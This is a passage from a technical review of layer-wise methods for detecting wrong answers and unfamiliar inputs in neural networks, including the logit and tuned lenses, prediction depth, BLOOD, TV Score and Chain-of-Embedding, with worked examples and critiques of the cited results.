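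Reading predictions from every layer takes almost no computation for three classes but a lot for a full vocabulary. The output matrix of Llama 3 8B has about 525 million weights, so applying it to the 31 earlier layers takes about 16 billion multiplications per generated token, roughly twice as many as the ordinary pass. The added delay is proportionally smaller, because a graphics processor can load the matrix once and apply it to all the layers together.

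If the answer has to be A, B, C or D, the monitor can use only those four rows of the matrix and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. This takes much less compute, but the results can differ from those over the full vocabulary. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration of Zero-Shot* (2026) notes that in the middle layers the top token of the full vocabulary is often an ordinary word, not an answer letter. A change of top token over the full vocabulary may therefore only mark the layer where letters become likely. The restricted reading ranks the letters at every layer, even where none of them is likely yet.

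### Decoders and encoders

In a decoder, the lens needs no training because the residual stream feeds a single output matrix that already covers every possible next token. But training applied that matrix only to the last layer's vectors, so earlier ones may not be readable. Curth and colleagues tested this on five families of decoders, using short stories about family relations that ended just before a word such as "grandson". In every model, the lens gave relation words a high probability only from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, though the exact depth differed between model families. A monitor that includes earlier layers may therefore record a mismatch between the hidden state and the output matrix rather than doubt about the answer.

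Predictions are harder to read from the intermediate layers of encoders. Developers usually add the classification head during fine-tuning and train it only on the last layer's pooled token. Nothing in training pushes the [CLS] vector at an earlier layer, such as layer 4, to separate the classes along the directions this head measures. Applying the head to an early layer may therefore give a nearly uniform prediction, or favour the same class for every input.

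Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, applied the final head to every layer of seven kinds of pretrained vision model. In vision transformers trained on labelled images, the early layers gave nearly uniform probabilities, and entropy dropped sharply only near the end. The top class also often differed between layers. Counting label changes in these models would mostly measure noise from applying the head to layers it doesn't fit. In contrast, the smaller versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave the same top class over broad ranges of layers.

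### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to correct the mismatch. It trains a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, and applies it before the usual reading:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\bigr).$$

The translators are trained to match the model's own final distribution on ordinary text, so nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. But they are trained additions to the model, so a monitor that uses them is no longer free of auxiliary heads. They are also large, with about 17 million weights each at Llama 3 8B's width of 4,096.

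The correction makes predictions from early layers clearly more accurate. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer language model. After the first layer, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the seventh, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%, and at the last layer both were 39.0%.

The same comparison shows that later layers don't always improve a prediction. Under the tuned lens, the top prediction was right at some layer for about 47% of tokens, but at the final layer for only 39%. For at least 8% of tokens, then, later layers replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

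The choice of lens depends on what the monitor should measure. The tuned lens estimates the final output from the information at a layer. Curth and colleagues preferred the logit lens because they wanted to know how close the hidden state already was to one from which the answer could be read directly.

### Measuring the path

Two distances between probability distributions are common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

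$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It depends on the order of the two distributions and has no upper limit, because a class that is likely under $p$ and almost impossible under $q$ can make it very large. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

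The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is the same in either order and never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A monitor can use $\mathrm{JS}(p_l, p_L)$ to measure how far the prediction at layer $l$ is from the final one, and $\mathrm{JS}(p_{l-1}, p_l)$ to measure how much layer $l$ changes the prediction.

Other measures use only the top label. Prediction depth is the first layer from which the label no longer changes:

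$$d = \min\{\,l : \arg\max p_j = \arg\max p_L \ \text{for all } j \ge l\,\}.$$

Baldock and colleagues introduced prediction depth in 2021 to measure how difficult an individual image is for a classifier. A simpler alternative is the share of layers whose top label matches the final layer's.

Suppose a six-layer classifier assigns a final probability of 0.90 to "positive" for each of two film reviews. The table gives invented predictions for each layer and their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer's prediction.

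| Layer | Review 1: probability of "positive" | Review 1: divergence | Review 2: probability of "positive" | Review 2: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.124 | 0.60 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.063 | 0.30 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.55 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.148 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The two reviews have the same maximum probability, margin and entropy, but their paths through the layers are very different. Review 1 has a prediction depth of 2, and five of its six layers agree with the final label. Review 2 has a prediction depth of 6, and only three layers agree. Over the first five layers, divergence from the final layer averages 0.042 for review 1 and 0.155 for review 2. The divergences between neighbouring layers add up to 0.035 for review 1 and 0.318 for review 2, and nearly half of the 0.318 comes from the last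 step.

Prediction depth and agreement can also both be high, because prediction depth is very sensitive to a single late change. If the prediction for review 2 had been positive in layers 1 to 4 and negative only in layer 5, its prediction depth would still be 6, but five of the six layers would agree with the final label.

A more serious problem is that divergence from the final layer can rank answers in the wrong order. If the early layers give both classes a probability of 0.5, as an encoder's head may do when applied too early, a final probability of 0.9 produces a divergence of 0.102 at each of those layers, while a final probability of 0.6 produces only 0.005. Divergence then rises with the final confidence, so a monitor that treats high divergence as a sign of uncertainty would flag the confident answer and pass the uncertain one.

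For generated text, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) defines a token's settling layer as the one where the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer's prediction falls below a threshold. It scores an answer by the share of its tokens that settle in the last part of the network. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a similar criterion, used alone, selects too many tokens to distinguish them usefully.

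### Persistence as a stopping rule

Persistence was first used to save computation. In patience-based early exit, which Zhou and colleagues proposed for BERT in 2020, a trained classifier at each layer predicts the label, and computation stops once the label has stayed the same for a set number of layers. If the rule requires two repeats in a row, computation for review 1 stops at layer 4, because layers 3 and 4 repeat the label from layer 2. Review 2 goes through every layer because its label never repeats twice in a row. The classifiers are auxiliary heads, but the same rule works with logit-lens readings.

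*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, tested a related rule on Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder with 28 layers. The rule stops when the rank of the correct next token has not changed for five layers. Predictions read at that point matched the full model's 95.7% of the time, but stopping there would have skipped only 5.1% of the layers.

A stopping rule only has to establish that later layers won't change the answer, so a good one may still be a poor monitor, which has to detect wrong answers. A model that has learned a common misconception may predict it at an early layer and at every layer after that.

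### Studies in favour of the hypothesis

Brothers and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 330 idioms with the last word removed. At each layer $l$, they measured the cross-entropy between the logit-lens distribution $p_l$ and the model's final predicted token $\hat y$, which equals $-\ln p_l(\hat y)$. The typical curves for right and wrong completions separated, and at the last layer the average was 0.43 for right completions and 1.91 for wrong ones. Cross-entropy at that layer detected wrong completions with an AUROC of 0.92.

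That AUROC uses only the final layer, though it is sometimes read as support for monitoring convergence. The score is the chosen token's negative log-probability at that layer. Because the model always chose its most likely token, the score ranks answers exactly as maximum probability does. The AUROC is a strong result for output confidence on idioms. The evidence about convergence consists of plots, with no AUROC for the path across layers.

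Brothers and colleagues compared each layer's prediction with the chosen token because this cross-entropy stays high at the last layer if the final distribution is flat. Divergence from the full final distribution falls to zero there for every input. They found cross-entropy useful for separating right from wrong completions, but their layer-by-layer scores therefore mix convergence with final confidence.

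Their most extreme examples suggest how far settling depth and final confidence overlap. The five completions with the highest final confidence settled between layers 20 and 38, and the five with the lowest settled between layers 40 and 48. Some completions that settled late were still correct. "Pie in the sky" settled only at layer 38 but ended with a probability above 0.99. In "Never mind", "mind" became the top prediction only at layer 48, with a probability of about 0.03.

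Rathi compared the final softmax probability with a score that combines how steadily the correct token's rank improves across layers, how early the token enters the top 100, and the share of layers in which it is in the top 10. Logistic regression on labelled predictions gave the top-10 share a weight of 0.86. Across 32,453 tokens of news, scientific abstracts, stories and social media posts, the score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the softmax probability.

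A live monitor could not compute this score because it requires knowing the correct token. That knowledge also gives the score an unfair advantage, since a prediction must be wrong if the correct token never comes near the top. A usable version would have to follow the token the model is about to output, and Rathi does not report results for one. The weights were also derived from labels in the same corpus used for evaluation. When the final probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, where a second signal would be most useful, softmax reached an AUROC of 0.837 and the path-based score only 0.601.

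In the project, when the correct token rose in rank only in the last quarter of the layers, the model's final prediction was wrong in 86.1% of cases, even when near-synonyms counted as right. The average final probability was 0.035 for this late group and 0.166 for tokens that rose early, so output confidence did separate the two groups to some extent, although Rathi argues that the final softmax cannot distinguish them.

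Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, also began with logit-lens readings. They found the Kullback-Leibler divergence too erratic for individual tokens and replaced it with $s_l$, the cosine similarity between the hidden state at layer $l$ and the final one. Their method finds the layer $\tau$ where the smoothed similarity curve bends most sharply, then computes two scores. The Semantic Stability Score is one minus the variance of the similarities up to the bend. The Convergence Confidence Score is the average slope after it:

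$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{l=\tau+1}^{L}(s_l - s_{l-1}) = \frac{1-s_\tau}{L-\tau}.$$

The sum simplifies because the intermediate terms cancel and the final state has a similarity of 1 with itself. The resulting score can be higher when convergence happens later. In a 32-layer model, a bend at layer 24 with a similarity of 0.6 gives a score of 0.05, while a bend at layer 30 with a similarity of 0.4 gives 0.30, or six times as much confidence. Under prediction depth, later convergence would usually mean less confidence, so Bu and colleagues' results do not straightforwardly support the idea that early settling means a reliable answer.

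The method averages the two scores for each token, then combines these averages across tokens using attention weights. On six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, it had a higher AUROC than all six alternatives, most of which required several sampled answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.775 for the best alternative.

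The ablations make it hard to say where this performance comes from. Used alone, the Semantic Stability Score had an AUROC below 0.5 in ten of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the Convergence Confidence Score had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.68. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SQuAD, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.50 separately and 0.72 together. That is a surprisingly large gain from an equally weighted average, even though two weak signals can complement each other.

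Part of the method's performance comes from the attention weights. When Bu and colleagues gave every token equal weight, the Llama model's AUROC on Natural Questions fell from 0.837 to 0.685. This version did worse than length-normalised entropy on all four datasets for the same model. The comparison also omits the obvious single-pass baseline, the log-probability of the greedy answer, which came close to the best resampling methods in Ou and colleagues' tests.

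### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

The studies above concern wrong answers. For OOD inputs, Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested whether predictions from intermediate layers help separate ImageNet photographs from images in four other datasets. The maximum probability at a single intermediate layer rarely separated them better than the maximum probability at the last layer, and the few improvements depended on the model.

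Averaging the maximum probability over several layers worked better for some models. The researchers chose the combination of up to five layers, always including the last, whose scores had the lowest entropy on unlabelled familiar images. With the CLIP ViT-B/16 model, this raised the average AUROC from 0.908 to 0.935. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 42% to 31%.

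The gain did not extend to every model and dataset. For the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, the share that passed stayed at about 37%, and averaging over more layers barely changed the results for supervised vision transformers. Even CLIP ViT-B/16 did worse on SUN, a dataset of scenes, where the share rose from 37% to 46%. The best combination of layers also differed between familiar datasets, so an operator would have to repeat the selection for each application.

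This method averages confidence and does not measure divergence or persistence, but its results are relevant to both. Intermediate predictions helped most in models whose layers gave meaningful predictions that differed from one another. In supervised vision transformers, where early predictions are close to uniform, including them helped little.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a given object, and used a tuned lens to follow the probability of "yes" through the layers. The prediction switched between "yes" and "no" more often as the noise or blur became stronger. It also switched more often for inconspicuous objects in clean images.

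Noise also pushed the final answers from "yes" towards "no", so extra switches probably accompany more errors. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test whether counting switches detects those errors, or whether it does so better than the final probability. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does better, because the gap in uncertainty between hallucinated and sound answers appeared several layers before the end but was widest at the final layer. An intermediate reading could therefore give an earlier warning without being more accurate.

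### Similar paths for right and wrong answers

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) provides the main evidence against the hypothesis. They tested five decoders with about 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 multiple-choice datasets, some in more than one version. They used a tuned lens restricted to the answer letters to track the probability, across layers, of the letter each model eventually chose.

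The probability of the chosen letter followed nearly the same average path for right and wrong answers, rising abruptly at about the same layers. The prediction depths of right and wrong answers also peaked at similar layers. The visible difference was a somewhat lower probability after the rise when the answer was wrong, which can already be measured from the final output.

Kim and colleagues also calculated the correlation between prediction depth and error for each model and dataset. Their text reports that 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.3, but in their table of 85 correlations, 95% are positive and 68% are below 0.3. The highest was 0.48. So wrong answers tended to settle later, but usually not by much.

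These correlations can be converted to AUROC, the measure used for monitors. If half the answers are wrong and the prediction depths for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, one of 0.3 to 0.67 and one of 0.48 to 0.78. These conversions are rough because prediction depth takes only whole-number values and error rates vary. They still suggest that "weak" correlations can provide a usable signal, comparable with the AUROC of 0.60 that token probabilities reached in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests on other questions.

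These correlations are also better evidence than the average paths, which can hide variation between questions. Right and wrong answers could have the same average path even if individual answers settled at very different layers. However, Kim and colleagues did not check whether prediction depth still predicts errors among answers with equal final confidence. If the answers that settle late also tend to have low confidence, a positive correlation does not show that the path adds information beyond final confidence.

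### Possible explanations for the disagreement

The task is probably the most important difference. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) applied the logit lens to four models, using 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. The ranking of the answer letters changed most abruptly at nearly the same layer for every dataset. In Qwen3-4B, this was always layer 25 of 36. On commonsense questions, the top-ranked letter's average accuracy was 0.26 before that layer, 0.87 from that layer on, and 0.86 at the final layer.

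The position stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of options from three to five, and fine-tuning moved it in only one of the eight cases they tested. This could explain why Kim and colleagues found such similar paths. If a model converts its answer into a letter at a fixed depth, prediction depth can't vary much with the model's uncertainty. The model may have computed the content of the answer earlier, in a form that the letters don't show. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that their readings leave out other forms of the same option, such as "b" or "second", which intermediate layers may favour.

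Answers do not all settle at one fixed layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change usually came at layer 18 of 32, but accuracy on one dataset was 0.59 from that layer on and 0.74 at the end, which means many answers must have changed later. A threshold on prediction depth also does not transfer between models, because settling at layer 25 is normal for Qwen3-4B but late for Llama-3.1-8B.

Ordinary text has the opposite problem, because the settling layer varies for reasons unrelated to whether an answer is right. In Rathi's tests, conjunctions settled at about layer 22 on average and proper nouns at about layer 28. Names are also much harder to predict than words such as "and". A path-based score can therefore look effective on mixed text partly by separating easy kinds of word from hard ones, even if it does poorly at telling right names from wrong ones. Multiple-choice tests remove this advantage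 because answer letters are all the same kind of token.

The choice of lens may also contribute. Rathi and Brothers et al. used the logit lens, under which an input can appear to settle late just because its hidden states take longer to line up with the output matrix. Kim et al. used the tuned lens, whose training removes part of that delay. But the lens can't be the full explanation, because Fedzechkina et al. also used a tuned lens and found that difficult images produced more answer changes. None of these studies compared the two lenses as error detectors on the same questions.

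The third candidate is the model's competence. Kim and colleagues found that the gap in prediction depth between wrong and right answers tended to be wider on datasets where a model did well. The trend was statistically significant for two of the smaller models and just short of significance for a third. The two largest models showed no significant trend, so it is hard to conclude that the signal will grow as models improve.

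Curth and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence. They varied the difficulty of their family stories by changing how many relations a model had to combine, from two to ten. In several of the larger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for the easier stories. In most of the smaller models, it began to emerge at the same layer regardless of difficulty.

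Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on these stories made the right answer appear in later layers for harder stories, especially in larger models. LoRA fine-tuning, which here adjusted only the attention weights through small added matrices, had little such effect. Two versions of the same model could therefore need different monitors, even if both answer the stories correctly.

These results concern difficulty rather than error. A competent model may use more layers on a hard question and still answer correctly, in which case late settling reflects useful computation and an alarm would be false. Late changes can also have causes unrelated to reasoning. On the ten-relation stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct relation first up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank line for the reader to fill in.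 Curth and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they did not use the prompt format from the model's training. Flagging those outputs would be correct, but the remedy would be to change the prompt.

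## Stability of hidden states and pooled tokens across layers

Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer only works if that layer's hidden states suit the output matrix. A monitor can avoid this problem by comparing hidden states from one layer to the next. Because training shapes the layers around familiar inputs, the hidden states of a familiar input might change smoothly across layers, or at least in a typical way, while those of an unfamiliar input do not. Smooth changes are not necessarily typical. A monitor can measure smoothness on a single input, but it needs a record of how hidden states change for familiar inputs to recognise a typical pattern.

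### Three measures of a path

Layer $l$ adds an update $u_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$ to the hidden state. Three quantities describe the resulting path:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adjacent-layer cosine} &= \frac{h_{l-1}\cdot h_l}{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_l\rVert}\\
\text{update length} &= \lVert u_l\rVert\\
\text{turn between updates} &= \arccos\frac{u_{l-1}\cdot u_l}{\lVert u_{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert u_l\rVert}
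\end{aligned}$$

The cosine is 1 if the hidden state keeps its direction and 0 if it rotates by 90 degrees. The turn is 0 if two successive updates point in the same direction.

Suppose the hidden states have two dimensions. Input A passes through (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), and input B passes through (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 0) and (5, 1).

| Step | Cosine, A | Cosine, B | Update length, both | Turn, A | Turn, B |
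|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 1.41 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.949 | 1.41 | 0° | 90° |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 1.41 | 0° | 90° |

A moves in a straight line and B zigzags, but only the turns make this difference obvious, because the update lengths are identical and the cosines are all close to 1. A's cosine rises at each step even though its update stays the same, because the hidden state grows longer and points more nearly in the direction of the update.

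### Which token to follow

Each token has its own path through the layers, so the monitor must pick one or combine several. In an encoder such as BERT, the [CLS] token starts from the same vector for every input and differs between inputs only through what attention brings in from other tokens. What it represents depends on training. BERT was pre-trained to use [CLS] to judge whether two passages belonged together. RoBERTa, a later encoder, dropped that task, so its equivalent token isn't trained to summarise a text until fine-tuning. A [CLS] path through the early layers may therefore have little to do with the classes.

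Averaging over all tokens can hide a large change in one of them. If 100 tokens all have the vector (1, 0) and a layer changes one of them to (0, 1), the cosine similarity between that token's vectors before and after the layer is 0, but the similarity between the means is 0.99995. Averaging over less text can help. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes gained about 3 to 6 points of AUROC on three models when their input represented a single reasoning step instead of a global mean.

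In a decoder, the last token's hidden state starts as the embedding of one word and ends as a prediction of the next, so a long path through the layers may only mean that the two words are very different. Similarity between hidden states also depends on the exact token position. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compares the final hidden states of ten sampled solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B, a small decoder. At the token just before the answer marker, the hidden states of two correct solutions were more similar than those of other pairs. At the start of the answer, cosine similarities clustered near 1 for every kind of pair, especially pairs of correct solutions, which were about to write the same answer.

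### Why raw cosines mislead

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports adjacent-layer cosines above 0.95 in late layers and labels those layers idle. These cosines are weaker evidence of idleness than they seem, because an update at right angles to the hidden state can be a third as long as the state and still leave a cosine of 0.95. The residual stream also tends to grow with depth in many decoders, which raises the cosine even if the updates stay the same size. For example, an update of length 1 at right angles gives a cosine of 0.894 when the hidden state has length 2, and 0.995 when it has length 10.

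*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) finds that the average length of the hidden states jumps between layers 42 and 43 of a 46-layer Gemma model. It treats layers from 42 onwards as not comparable with a reference layer in the middle of the network. A monitor that added up update lengths across all layers would mostly measure that jump.

A different problem is that a few very large dimensions can dominate the cosine between two vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that as few as one to three dimensions can do this in models such as BERT and GPT-2. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, −1) point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Giving both a third coordinate of 50 raises it to 0.992.

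Centring subtracts the average hidden state of a sample of ordinary inputs, separately at each layer. If that average is (0, 0, 50), the two vectors in the example have a cosine of −1 again. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation also stops dimensions with a large spread from dominating. Scaling every vector to length 1 makes update lengths comparable across layers but doesn't change the cosine, which doesn't depend on length. The drawback of centring for monitoring is that a very ordinary input ends up close to zero, where small fluctuations can change its direction a lot, so its cosines may be low because it is typical.

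### Hidden-state saturation

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses the raw cosine to save computation by letting a text generator stop at an intermediate layer once a confidence measure passes a threshold. One of the paper's three measures, hidden-state saturation, is the cosine between a token's hidden states at the current layer and the previous one. The cosine requires about three multiplications for each dimension of the hidden state, while computing a prediction over a vocabulary of 32,000 requires 32,000.

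An error in an early token can affect everything the model writes afterwards, so the threshold starts high and relaxes as the text grows:

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $\lambda$ is the base threshold, $t$ the position, $N$ the maximum length and $\tau$ the rate of decay. The possible savings are large. On news summaries, an idealised rule that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final one used only 1.53 of eight layers on average, with almost no loss of quality.

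Schuster and colleagues trained their model, a version of the encoder-decoder T5, with a loss at every layer, so saturation may behave differently in an ordinary decoder. Their stopping rule, like any other, would also accept a hidden state that has settled on a wrong token.

### BLOOD: smoothness between layers

BLOOD, short for Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection, is a direct test of the smoothness idea on encoders. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, call a transformation smooth if nearby hidden states come out close together. They measure this with the Jacobian $J_l$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the next hidden state changes with number $j$ of the current one. The score is the sum of its squared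 entries:

$$\phi_l = \lVert J_l\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_{l+1,i}}{\partial h_{l,j}}\right)^2.$$

A high value means that small differences between hidden states grow, which BLOOD uses as a sign of an OOD input. The value does not measure how far a layer moves a hidden state. If a layer added the same large vector to every hidden state, the updates would be large, but the Jacobian would be the same as that of a layer that left hidden states unchanged.

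For 768-dimensional hidden states, the Jacobian has about 590,000 entries, and computing it in full would take 768 derivative calculations per layer. BLOOD estimates the sum from random vectors $v$ and $w$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w^{\top} J_l\, v)^2\bigr] = \lVert J_l\rVert_F^2.$$

The identity holds because expanding the square gives each squared entry once, plus cross terms that average to zero. For example, let $J$ have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), so that its squared entries sum to 6, and let the entries of $v$ and $w$ be 1 or −1 at random. Up to sign there are four combinations, for which the square is 16, 4, 4 and 0, and these average to 6.

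Jelenić and colleagues average a squared term over 50 pairs of normally distributed vectors at each layer. The term varies so much between pairs that the standard error of the average is still at least 20% of the true value.

The estimator needs more computation than a plain forward pass. Each product $J_l v$ takes roughly as much arithmetic as another run through the layer, although software can compute it without a backward pass. Fifty products at every layer could take about as much computation as 50 extra passes, the same as Monte Carlo dropout. Scoring only the last transition takes a fraction of that, and tracking only the [CLS] token could reduce it further. However, BLOOD needs no training data, labels or auxiliary head.

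The experiments used RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two 12-layer encoders fine-tuned on eight text-classification datasets, and tracked the [CLS] token across layers. The OOD inputs came from a large general text corpus. The table gives AUROC for BLOOD on the last layer transition, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | RoBERTa: BLOOD | Maximum probability | Energy | ELECTRA: BLOOD | Maximum probability | Energy |
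|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Subjectivity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| News topics | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Question types | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Patents | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Product reviews | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Film genres | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
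| Newsgroups | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

BLOOD beat energy on all eight datasets with ELECTRA but on only three with RoBERTa. A method that stores statistics of the training features did better than BLOOD in 15 of the 16 cases.

The best choice of layers also varied. Averaging the score over all layers raised RoBERTa's AUROC on news topics from 0.62 to 0.77 but lowered it on film sentiment from 0.73 to 0.51. An operator without OOD examples would not know which version to use. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five runs for RoBERTa on film sentiment.

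BLOOD detects a difference in smoothness between familiar and unfamiliar texts, which Jelenić and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. It changed ELECTRA's hidden states more for familiar texts than for unfamiliar ones, and seems to have smoothed the transformations between layers for the familiar texts. On the harder datasets, RoBERTa's hidden states changed about as much for unfamiliar texts as for familiar ones, and the transformations for the unfamiliar texts became sharper, which widened the difference.

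This account predicts that BLOOD should do worse on easier tasks, and it did in five of six comparisons in which the researchers reduced the number of classes. Maximum probability improved in all six. For example, when they cut the patent data from nine classes to two, BLOOD's AUROC on ELECTRA fell from 0.97 to 0.72, while maximum probability's rose from 0.79 to 0.93.

BLOOD is also weak at detecting new classes. When half of the newsgroup topics were held back as OOD inputs, it scored 0.62 on RoBERTa, against 0.69 for maximum probability, and the two were about level on ELECTRA. BLOOD did better when the task stayed the same but the source changed. For models trained on film sentiment and given Yelp reviews, it scored 0.63 on RoBERTa and 0.59 on ELECTRA, against 0.54 and 0.43 for maximum probability. But both models classified the Yelp reviews more accurately than the film reviews, so flagging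 the Yelp reviews would correctly detect the change of source but hinder anyone looking for mistakes.

BLOOD's results on images were mixed. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, it detected house-number images slightly better than energy did (0.89 against 0.88), but with the easier CIFAR-10, it did worse (0.92 against 0.996). On convolutional networks, the last-transition score was at or far below chance.

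### Trajectory volatility on unfamiliar mathematics

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, study the path of hidden states across layers because the final hidden states of mathematical answers are so similar. Numerical answers reuse a handful of tokens (one set of easy arithmetic answers had 14 distinct tokens among 16,136), so unrelated problems end with nearly the same hidden state. The researchers argue that the paths must therefore contain more of the difference between problems. Their proof assumes that hidden states at different layers are independent, but the residual stream makes them dependent, so the evidence for the claim has to come from the experiments.

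One study fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 360 arithmetic word problems and averaged the hidden states of the answer tokens at each layer. For every kind of problem, this average changed little from one layer to the next until about layer 20. The changes then grew for a few layers, after which they shrank again on familiar problems but stayed large on unfamiliar ones.

Their detector, TV Score, does not use update lengths directly. It fits a normal distribution to the familiar hidden states $y_l$ at each layer, with mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$, and tracks how the distance from that distribution changes:

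$$f_l = (y_l-\mu_l)^{\top}\Sigma_l^{-1}(y_l-\mu_l), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lvert f_l - f_{l-1}\rvert.$$

This score tests whether a hidden state's path through the layers is typical, and it requires stored statistics for every layer. A jump from one side of the familiar cluster to the other adds nothing to the score if the hidden state stays the same distance from the cluster.

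| Model and OOD problems | TV Score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, competition mathematics | 0.988 | 0.856 |
| Llama2-7B, other word problems | 0.926 | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 XL, competition mathematics | 0.935 | 0.863 |
| GPT-2 XL, other word problems | 0.949 | 0.832 |

These AUROC values are very high, but there are reasons for caution. A covariance matrix estimated in 4,096 dimensions from only 360 examples has no inverse, so the scores depend on how the software handles this. A variant that smooths the path before scoring it dropped to an AUROC of 0.570 for Llama2-7B on other word problems, even with the best of five settings. TV Score is also a poor guide to wrong answers, since its rank correlation with correctness is only 0.12 to 0.16.

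### Chain-of-Embedding

Five months later, a team with the same lead authors proposed a path score for wrong answers that needs no stored statistics. In Chain-of-Embedding, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, again average the answer's token vectors at each layer. From one layer to the next, they measure the length $M_l$ of the update and the angle $A_l$ between the two hidden states, which is the arccosine of the adjacent-layer cosine. They divide both by the same quantities measured directly from the input embedding to the last layer:

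$$\mathrm{Mag} = \frac1L\sum_l \frac{M_l}{\lVert h_L-h_0\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{Ang} = \frac1L\sum_l \frac{A_l}{A(h_0,h_L)}.$$

Mag multiplied by the number of layers equals the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio is 1 when the path is straight and increases as the path becomes less direct.

In Qwen2-7B, the hidden states for correct answers took a longer, less direct path across layers than those for wrong answers, but changed direction less. *D²HScore* (2025) describes Chain-of-Embedding as a test of semantic stability, which fits the smaller changes of direction but not the longer paths.

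The simpler of the two scores, CoE-R, is Mag minus Ang. The other, CoE-C, treats each layer as an arrow with length $M_l$ and direction $A_l$ and takes the length of the average arrow:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac1L\,\Bigl|\sum_l M_l\,e^{iA_l}\Bigr|.$$

CoE-C penalises uneven angles rather than large ones, because adding the same angle at every layer would rotate all the arrows together and leave the score unchanged. It also uses raw lengths, so it is sensitive to the overall scale of the hidden states.

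The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

| Task | CoE-R | CoE-C | Output entropy |
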